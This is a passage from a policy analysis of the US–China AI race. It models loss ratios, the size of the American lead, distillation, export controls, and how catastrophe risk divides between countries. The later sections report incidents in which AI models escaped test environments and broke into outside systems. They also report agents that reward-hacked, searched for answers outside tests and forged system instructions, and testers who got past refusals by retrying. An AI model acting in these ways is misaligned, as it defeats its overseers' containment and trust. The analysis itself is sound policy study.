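Suppose the United States has a capability of 100 and China has 80, and a joint project would add 20 to each. If ψ is 0, American security rises from 100 to 120. If ψ is 1, American security stays at 20, because China's gain cancels America's. If ψ is 1.5, American security falls from −20 to −30, and the United States should refuse the project even though it would make American AI better.

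Strong concern for relative power can lead a state to make choices that few citizens would make for themselves. *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (2016) simulates powers that want both to be strong and to dominate one another. Each one's utility is roughly its size to the power of 2.5, divided by the sum of everyone's squared sizes. Two powers of size 1 each have a utility of 0.50, which rises to 0.71 if both double in size. But a power would do slightly better, at 0.72, if it instead shrank by a tenth and its rival shrank by half. Few households would give up a tenth of their wealth to halve that of foreigners if everyone's wealth could double instead.

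A national cost-benefit analysis adds up what happens to citizens, so it should count relative power only for its effects on them. Being stronger than China benefits Americans because it makes coercion and conquest less likely. d and q already include that benefit, so a separate bonus for being ahead would count it twice. Likewise, ψ should reflect the harm that a particular Chinese capability could do to Americans, so it would be positive for hacking tools and negative for a cancer drug that Americans could buy.

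A cost-benefit analysis could reasonably include the loss of national pride, since it accepts people's preferences as they are and Americans might pay to live in the world's leading power. But the amounts would have to be enormous to matter here. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American who would pay $100,000 purely for national pride adds only 0.01 to d. After 1945 Britain fell far behind the two superpowers, and most Britons went on getting richer and electing their own governments. However, the country that replaced Britain as the leading Western power was an ally, so Britain's experience is weak evidence about being overtaken by an enemy.

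### Ways to price domination

**Defence spending** is very weak evidence of what a country will pay to stay independent, because nobody knows how much it lowers the chance of foreign domination. The United States spends, in round figures, $1 trillion a year. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. If the defence budget is only just worth its cost and lowers the chance of domination by one percentage point a year, the implied loss from domination is $100 trillion, which gives a d of about 0.03. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, d is about 0.29. The money also protects allies and shipping, and Congress doesn't set the amount by asking citizens what their independence is worth to them.

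**Lost income** is easier to calculate. If equal percentage cuts are equally painful, Currie's d of about 0.06 for a 30% cut implies a d of about 0.12 for permanently halving everyone's consumption. Forgone gains also count as a loss. If victory would make Americans ten times richer and defeat would leave their incomes unchanged, the same approach gives about 0.28. These figures leave out freedom, safety and self-government.

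**Deaths under earlier regimes** cover one of those missing losses. Aschenbrenner quotes estimates that 40 to 80 million people died under Mao. That was about 6 to 12% of China's population of roughly 650 million around 1960, and would add 0.06 to 0.12 to d. But Mao was ruling his own country, and many of the victims starved because of his economic policies. Foreign occupations vary even more. Under German occupation in the Second World War, Poland lost about a sixth of its population and Denmark well under 1%. An average of such cases would not predict how China would treat Americans, especially if robots had made their labour worthless.

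**Willingness to risk death for independence** looks like the most direct measure of this loss. If someone would accept a 10% chance of death to escape certain domination, then domination is at least a tenth as bad as death for that person (d ≥ 0.1). Many people have taken larger risks in wars of independence. But soldiers also fight out of duty or loyalty, or because the state conscripts them, and one soldier barely changes who wins. Those who volunteer may also value independence more than their neighbours do.

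Governments' choices are no better as evidence. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. That choice would reflect how bad officials think domination would be. Citizens would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and officials have more to lose from a change of government than most people do.

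### Whether domination could be worse than catastrophe

If catastrophe means that everyone dies, we can write the loss ratio for any single outcome as

d = 1 − (value of life under the rival ÷ value of life after winning)

So d is above 1 only if life under the rival has a negative value, meaning that people would be better off dead. A longer tyranny would harm more generations, but extinction would prevent those generations from living at all. If their lives would still be worth living, d stays below 1 even if the tyranny is permanent.

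Some lives under the worst regimes may well be worse than death, and a state with superintelligence could be crueller than any in history. But most people who have lived under harsh dictatorships have tried to stay alive and had children. In a footnote to *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, although they leave this out of their payoffs.

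A d above 1 also has the strange consequence that citizens' expected loss falls as the rival's AI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose d is 1.2 and the rival has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first. The citizens' expected loss if it does finish first is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.17. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, the expected loss would drop to 1.10. If China finished first, Americans who accepted this value of d would have to hope that Chinese AI escaped control and killed them, because that would spare them from Chinese rule.

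A more plausible way to get above 1 is to suppose that a catastrophe might leave people alive but permanently powerless, under AI systems that treat them fairly well. Someone could reasonably prefer that to a cruel human dictator. The argument works only if such catastrophes are likely enough to make the average catastrophe much less bad than extinction.

Even then, conquest is only one of the outcomes averaged in d. The believer in the example gives conquest a 40% chance, so with the other outcomes unchanged, it would have to be about 2.3 times as bad as catastrophe to raise d to 1. The sceptic gives it a 3% chance, so it would have to be about 32 times as bad.

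## How large the lead is and how much of it safety measures would use

A government can use the loss ratio to judge how much to fear a rival's victory. Whether a particular delay makes that victory more likely depends on the lead, which is how many months one country's best AI models are ahead of another's.

### How researchers measure the gap

Chinese AI models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, Epoch calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure of six and a half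 months, based on dozens of tests.

The measured lead fluctuates because companies release models at intervals. In Epoch's data to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, which came out that April. The gap was therefore about eight months and growing daily, whatever progress Chinese researchers had made in the meantime, but the release of a Chinese model that overtook o3 could have cut it by months at once.

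A government considering a slowdown also needs a forecast of the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the usual measure backward-looking, because it shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two can differ a lot. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap of eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. This is roughly a comparison of China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, a follower would need nearly seven months to gain eight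 points.

The same lag can look trivial as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global reported under the headline *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. The Chinese score was only 5% lower, but at 14 points a year, the difference is more than six months of progress.

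None of these measures is precise enough to detect a small delay. A month of progress adds about 1.2 points, barely more than the difference Epoch ignores. Epoch's error range for GPT-5.2 runs from 148.8 to 157.2, a span equal to about seven months of progress.

### What the measures miss

Epoch dates each model from its public release. In a December 2026 analysis of what an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI, ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The analysis therefore adds two months to the American lead. The two-month figure is a personal estimate that outsiders can't check, but the lead is probably longer than public release dates indicate.

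Benchmarks also measure how good one copy of a model is, while a country's power depends partly on how many copies it can run and what it does with them. The United States is further ahead on this count than the seven-month figure suggests. Its leading companies have far more computing power, which they need both to train models and to serve them, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A country that is behind could still make up for a weaker model by putting it to use sooner, as Anthropic fears the Chinese armed forces will. Nobody seems to have a measure of military adoption comparable to Epoch's index, so people rely on beliefs about Chinese energy, robots and talent, which may have little to do with frontier AI.

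The lag also varies by skill. According to ChinaTalk, China appears to be closest in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. A model that is good at this can help build its successor or attack other people's computers, so an average across all skills may overstate the American lead in the skills that matter most for security.

### Compute, distillation and the missing six months

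A seven-month lead is surprisingly short given how much more computing power American companies have than Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP looked at how capabilities have grown with compute and concluded that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference between 13 months and seven mainly to Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which it thinks shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

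A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months of lead. If distillation recovers 6.5 months, it helps China as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours makes.

Both numbers are uncertain. IFP calibrated the figure for distillation on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. The compute ratio depends on what is counted. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of just over five to one. That analysis compares whole countries, while IFP compares leading companies, so both figures may be right. But at 3.25 months per doubling, a five-to-one advantage gives a lead of less than eight months. That is close to the lead Epoch observes, so there would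 be almost no difference between the two for distillation to explain.

Some people who train models also doubt that distillation helps so much. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start before its main training in reasoning, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Beren, whose own company also distils models, thinks Chinese companies do it because it is cheaper and less trouble than hiring experts, of whom China has plenty. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a position in between, describing huge gains in skills for which a company has no training process of its own and more routine help elsewhere.

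Distillation is only one way for Chinese companies to follow American ones. They can also wait for American companies to prove that a technique works, buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price, read research posts, hire people or steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to avoid the wind, and suspects that it is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Even if Beren is right about distillation, China could still depend heavily on American progress.

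### What would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed

ChinaTalk argues that if the United States slowed its AI development, China would slow down too, because China gains speed by following the United States. Many people assume instead that China would continue at the same rate, in which case a seven-month American halt would erase a seven-month lead and a longer halt would put China ahead. ChinaTalk's analysis considers two kinds of slowdown.

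In one scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models so that they can test them for safety. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it, because Chinese companies would have only older American models to learn from.

Holding models back can lengthen the American lead while making it appear to shrink. Suppose that Chinese companies working alone would be 13 months behind, and that learning from American models halves their distance from the best one they can access. If American companies release models immediately, China is 6.5 months behind. If they hold models back for six months, China working alone would be seven months behind the best public model, and learning from that model cuts the gap to 3.5 months. But China is 9.5 months behind the best American model, which is still unreleased. The delay has lengthened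 the true lead by three months, while the lead measured from public models has shrunk by three. A government that looked only at public models might therefore abandon a policy that was working.

The result depends on secrecy, since a company that keeps its best model unreleased gains nothing if spies copy it. Holding models back also doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. It gives safety researchers more time to test each model before the public uses it, but no more time before dangerous models exist.

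ChinaTalk's other scenario slows that growth by limiting the compute American companies may use or the extent to which AI may automate their research. The analysis concludes that this would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Capability rises with each doubling of compute, so companies can give up a large share of their chips and lose fairly little of their lead. Halving American compute would cut the 13-month figure by one doubling, to 9.75 months. If drafting still closes half of that, the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to about 4.9. If drafting is instead worth a fixed 6.5 months, the lead falls to 3.25. No published evidence settles which assumption is right.

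Limits on automated research are harder to assess. If AI is beginning to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, a company that gives up that help loses more every month, and counting chips does not measure that loss. China's chip shortage would also restrict its automated research, but China might continue that research even if American companies stopped. The common fear of a slowdown is most plausible in this case.

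American efforts to prevent distillation complicate the argument further. Anthropic reports early signs that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says that testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that such measures will stop distillation. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. A coding model's actions also stay visible when its reasoning is hidden. Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in a campaign aimed largely at software engineering. Distillation also has many lawful uses, so companies have to distinguish copiers from ordinary customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop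 its Olmo 3 models.

If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But China would then have less to lose from an American slowdown, because it would be working mostly alone. ChinaTalk's claim that China slows when America does is strongest when China copies a lot, which is also when the lead is shortest.

### Amodei's rule and the part played by export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes slowing AI development without halting it, and by no more than the democracies' lead. If they slow down by more than that, he warns in a passage that Qian quotes, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to a Reuters report that Qi relays.

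The rule can be written as a formula. Let L be the lead in months and k the share of an American delay that also delays China. The longest delay that leaves the United States level is

longest delay = L ÷ (1 − k)

If China continues at the same rate, k is 0 and a seven-month lead permits a seven-month delay, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. A seven-month lead permits a one-year delay only if k is at least 0.42, and a two-year delay only if k is at least 0.71. Read literally, Amodei's rule assumes that China does not slow. If drafting closes half the gap, k is 0.5, so on the IFP figures a 6.5-month lead permits a 13-month delay.

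Preventing distillation would not extend that limit in this model, since a 13-month lead with a k of 0 also permits a 13-month delay. But it would keep the United States further ahead until the delay reached that limit. After a six-month delay, the lead would be seven months if China worked alone and 3.5 months if it kept drafting.

Amodei would also make room for safety measures by enlarging the lead, which he wants democracies to keep "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In the second part of his essay, published in November 2026, he still wants Washington to seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". On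 this view, export controls are a kind of safety measure, because each month they delay China is a month American companies can use for testing.

Such controls could still restrict much of China's computing power. 80,000 Hours gives an estimate that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some are bought legally and some are smuggled, but the largest share is rented in foreign data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggling a further fifth. The US Commerce Department has now issued rules that make remote access much harder, and Nvidia has begun to track the location of its chips.

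If the new rules cut off both channels completely, China would lose roughly 45% of its compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about 2.8 months to the lead expected from compute alone. Drafting closes half the gap, so the actual lead would grow by about 1.4 months. This is useful, but much less than the year or two Amodei wants.

The real effect could be smaller and is unlikely to last. China's large technology companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find them computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Mint expects the effect to be strongest within the next year and to hit hardest at smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no other business to support them through a slow period. Tencent has already said training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Enforcement seems to matter as much as the rules. When Malaysia began to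 require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

Extending the lead improves safety only if the extra time is used for safety measures. If American companies used it to build more capable models sooner, the controls would lower the chance that China is first but leave the chance of an American catastrophe unchanged. Amodei's proposals guard against this by combining controls with limits on the pace of development, but a government could easily adopt the controls alone.

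### From months of delay to Δq

President Trump, arguing against a slowdown, has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Sacks's claim that every month counts fits the same picture of a race in which the first country across the finish line takes everything. If AI competition has no finish line, losing a month shrinks the US lead but may have little effect on which country ends up dominant.

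To work out the difference, suppose the best guess is that the United States will be seven months ahead when advanced AI arrives. We can describe the uncertainty around that guess with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 8.3 months, chosen to give China a 20% chance of being first, the same q as in the earlier example. Every month of lead that the United States gives up moves the whole curve one month towards China.

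If the race has a sharp finish line, China dominates if it is ahead at all, so Δq is the rise in the chance that China is first. In a gradual contest, a country needs a long lead to turn better AI into lasting power over others. The table uses a 12-month lead as the threshold, the low end of the one-to-three-year range in which Aschenbrenner expects a decisive military advantage. With that threshold, China's chance of dominating starts at about 1%.

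| Months of lead given up | Δq with a sharp finish line | Δq in a gradual contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Giving up a month of the lead raises the chance of Chinese dominance almost nine times as much with a sharp finish line as in a gradual contest. The table also shows a weakness in Amodei's rule. If the United States gave up all seven months, the best guess is that it would be level with China, which would then have an even chance of winning if there were a sharp finish line. A government that believed in such a line should therefore stop well before giving up the whole lead. In a gradual contest, giving up the whole lead would raise the chance of Chinese dominance by only six percentage points.

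The two columns need different values of d. With a sharp finish line, d can stay at 0.3. In a gradual contest, the table includes only the cases in which China gains lasting power, so the loss is larger, say 0.6. The safety measure in the earlier example produced a gain of 0.016. If we ignore any difference between American and Chinese accident risks, that gain justifies giving up about a month and a half of lead with a sharp finish line and about four months in a gradual contest. If China slows by half as much as the United States, the permissible delays double, to three months and more than eight.

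These figures depend on the assumed probability of a near tie. The even spread of outcomes used earlier to convert weeks of delay into Δq makes a near tie more likely, so each month of lead given up adds nearly 0.07 to q, twice as much as here. A threshold longer or shorter than 12 months would change the last column substantially.

The gradual column also omits the effect of delay on the United States' own chance of becoming dominant. With the same 12-month threshold, that chance starts at 27%, and giving up one month cuts it by nearly four percentage points. A short delay therefore mainly makes it less likely that anyone dominates. Officials who want American dominance will count its lower chance as a loss. If American dominance is worth even 0.1 to American citizens, they lose about 0.004 from the first month's reduction in that chance, compared with 0.0024 from the added danger of Chinese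 dominance. People who worry only about being dominated can ignore the larger loss, which may be one reason they see so much less loss in slowing down than people who want to win.

Experience so far fits a gradual contest better. The United States has been four to 14 months ahead of China since 2023 without gaining lasting power over it. But present models fall short of advanced AI, and Aschenbrenner could still be right that a few months would be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

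## Whether the catastrophe would come from a country's own developers or its rival's

Washington can regulate OpenAI, but it cannot regulate DeepSeek. How far a government can protect its citizens from an AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on whose systems would cause it. Own-origin risk is the chance of catastrophe from systems that a country's own developers build, and rival-origin risk is the chance from systems that its rival's developers build. In the symbols of the earlier formula,

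own-origin share = (1 − q) · r_o ÷ [(1 − q) · r_o + q · r_r]

In the running example, the rival has a 20% chance of being first (q), and its systems carry a 15% risk of catastrophe (r_r), against 10% for the country's own (r_o). The risk of a catastrophe from the country's own systems is therefore 8%, and from the rival's 3%. The country's own developers account for about 73% of the total (the own-origin share), even though their systems are less risky, because they are four times as likely to be first. With q and r_o unchanged, the own-origin share would fall to 50% only if r_r rose to 40%, four times r_o.

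Delay also causes a larger expected loss when the rival is riskier. The safety measure in the example produces a gain of 0.016 and, at a loss ratio of 0.3, a loss of about 0.010. If the rival's risk, r_r, is 0.40, the loss rises to 0.03 × (0.58 − 0.08), or 0.015, and the measure barely passes. Its break-even loss ratio drops from about 0.55 to 0.36. Someone who has little fear of Chinese rule could therefore still oppose a slowdown because they expect Chinese developers to be reckless.

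Ord's 10% and the survey medians that Jones cites are estimates for AI as a whole, so they don't show how the risk divides between countries. An official has to work that out from evidence about who is likely to be first and how carefully each side works.

### Why most of the risk is probably American for now

America's lead and its sixteenfold advantage in computing power suggest a low q. 80,000 Hours adds that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, so the advantage would probably grow if China could no longer buy or rent American chips. If both countries were equally careful, the own-origin share would be 1 − q, or 80%.

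The incidents of 2026 also came mainly from American systems. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had escaped from testing environments and broken into outside organisations' computers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. These incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe, but they show that leading American companies have sometimes failed to contain their own models, which is a reason to take r_o seriously.

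The lack of similar reports from China may only mean that Chinese models are weaker. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. The behaviour of Chinese models that trail by months is weak evidence about r_r, which is the risk if China is first and its models are the most capable in the world.

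Chinese models show signs of the same underlying tendencies. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026. He found reward hacking throughout, in which AI agents raised their scores in ways their developers had not intended. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. But no paper described an agent breaking out of a properly configured test environment or harming an outside organisation, and Colville knew of no independent evaluator who had found such a case.

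The closest Chinese parallel to the American break-ins involved Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. The American security firm Frontier Security said in August that the model had escaped a test environment developed by the British government, though it did not try to break into anyone else's systems. Colville describes the environment as misconfigured, since it allowed access to a list of websites including GitHub, and Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. This was milder than the American break-ins. However, Moon (2026) notes in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that Kimi K3 was already available to the public, while the American incidents involved unreleased models or models with lowered safeguards.

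A serious Chinese incident might also stay secret. Neither country generally requires companies to tell the public about incidents, but China's 2025 regulations require them to report serious ones to the authorities. In the United States, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, told the public about the break-in there before OpenAI published its account. Colville thinks victims in China would be less likely to speak out. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, expects Beijing to close itself off after a major incident, as it did with Covid-19.

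Suppose that three Chinese companies had each had an incident like those in the United States. If each incident had a one-in-four chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.75³, or 42%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be under 1%. The lack of reported incidents in China is therefore good evidence that none have happened only if we think they would usually become public. American companies are not especially open either. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) points out that whoever reports a failure is harmed by doing so, while everyone else benefits.

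### How careful each country's developers are

Safety practices give a more direct comparison than incidents. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects whistleblowers. The table gives the results for the American and Chinese companies, and France's Mistral, which was also graded, came last.

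| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (highest possible 4.3) | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |

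The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese 0.74. But the American companies range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the national averages. Which American company is first may therefore matter more to r_o than nationality matters to the gap between r_o and r_r. No company, including the highest-scoring, gets above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach dangerous limits.

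The grades also partly measure openness. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they rest largely on public documents and a survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the reviewers attribute much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's credit for safety to Chinese regulation.

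The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found that only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had one by the day of launch. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

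Tests of the models themselves depend less on company documents. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, gives models a risk index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families had stable, low scores, while the scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked and then fell. This is evidence that the American models were safer and that the Chinese models improved. The later news is mixed. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter in 2026 reported first that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and then that risk indices had risen severalfold.

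The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that evaluate AI models, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but that it was much less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, whereas they did so in about 20. For these tests, the evaluators switched off the safeguards that the American models have in public use, so the comparison shows which models could do more harm without restrictions.

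CAISI is part of the US government, so its assessments of Chinese models may be biased. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Chinese companies also have an interest in making their models look good. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind on tests CAISI had chosen in advance. The Kimi K3 result is harder to dismiss as a product of American rivalry because Britain took part in the evaluation.

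This evidence makes it reasonable to set r_r somewhat above r_o, but it does not come close to showing that r_r is four times r_o. Safety grades and refusal rates don't convert into probabilities of catastrophe, and a Chinese company that eventually built the first advanced AI might behave quite differently from today's companies.

### What Chinese rules add

Chinese officials have written about loss of control for several years. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a government-backed framework warned in 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A revised version in 2025 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The Korea Times reports that the third version, from September 2026, warned that AI's progress was becoming self-accelerating and could move beyond human control.

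Some of this has begun to affect policy. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The Chinese standards body's report on agents deals mainly with more immediate dangers, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on how independently agents may act, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

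China's AI rules have a gap for the most capable models. SemiAnalysis says that the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and that the new framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes did not appear to be set up to test models itself at the time of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the risk is unlikely to materialize soon.

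The American government isn't obviously stricter than China's. Colville describes American companies as largely regulating themselves. In 2023, China made its companies delay their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. If Beijing became convinced that a model was dangerous, it could probably stop the release faster than Washington could.

At least one prominent Chinese scientist is publicly urging caution. In September 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety, wrote in a Communist Party newspaper that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable. But Colville notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said superintelligence and self-improving AI are his company's goals. An American official estimating r_r has to guess which of the two men will have more influence by the time it matters.

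### Open-weight models and the risk from second place

The formula assigns the risk to whichever country is first, so it leaves out a danger from the country behind. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including a terrorist group in a third country, can modify them and run them privately. A Chinese model might therefore help cause a catastrophe even if the United States stayed ahead.

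In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI warns that this estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026. UK AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and their safeguards did little to hinder the testing. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers tried again a few times. An attack run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

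The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Openness also has safety benefits. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

We can add this danger to the calculation as f, the chance that the rival's models cause a catastrophe even when the country is first. If f is 0.02, it adds 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.016, to the total. The share from the country's own developers then falls from 73% to 63%, and safety rules for American developers would not reduce the added risk.

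Current open-weight models seem far from able to cause a catastrophe. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the network had no active defenders. A future open model that can help someone make a biological weapon is more worrying, and a lag of a few months would give governments little time to prepare for it. We can't infer the length of that lag from the cyber estimate.

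Beijing has so far allowed these releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that the open distribution of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 has brought China influence and goodwill abroad, and that officials did not see it as an unacceptable risk. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes signs that China may start to treat some models more strictly than others, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Concordia AI.

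### Stolen weights, copied outputs and rented chips

Some systems have origins in both countries. If Chinese spies stole an American model and it escaped their control, the catastrophe would come from a system that Americans built and Chinese operators ran. Much like someone who downloads an open-weight model, the thieves could use the model's abilities without the company monitoring them or being able to ban them. The model would keep any training to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that people with access to its weights can often undo such training easily.

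When a Chinese company distills an American model, it builds its own system and chooses its own safeguards, so it seems right to count most of the risk as Chinese. But the American model's outputs may have helped the system become dangerous sooner.

Safeguards on American models might still slow the spread of some dangerous skills to China by limiting what developers there can copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks, possibly because public American models restrict requests for help with them and so provide fewer good examples to copy. This is a guess about one model, though, and Kimi K3 readily attempts attacks, which suggests that the restrictions don't carry over.

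American companies can also build on Chinese models. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now have a Chinese model as their base, according to the Trivium podcast. If an American company turns one of these into an autonomous agent, Washington can regulate the company but not the Chinese work underlying the agent.

A government deciding what to do should ask who could prevent a disaster more than who would build the system. Both governments may be able to prevent the same disaster, so the shares of risk that each could prevent can add up to more than 100%. If a third of the rival-origin risk in the main example depended on stolen weights or copied outputs that American companies could have protected, American policy could affect 0.09 of the total risk of 0.11, or 82%, instead of 73%.

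Rented computing power may extend that reach. Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, according to 80,000 Hours, and the US government could attach safety conditions to such contracts instead of only banning them. But China would probably develop many of the same abilities later on its own, so some of the danger that looks preventable would only be delayed.

### How much risk one government can remove

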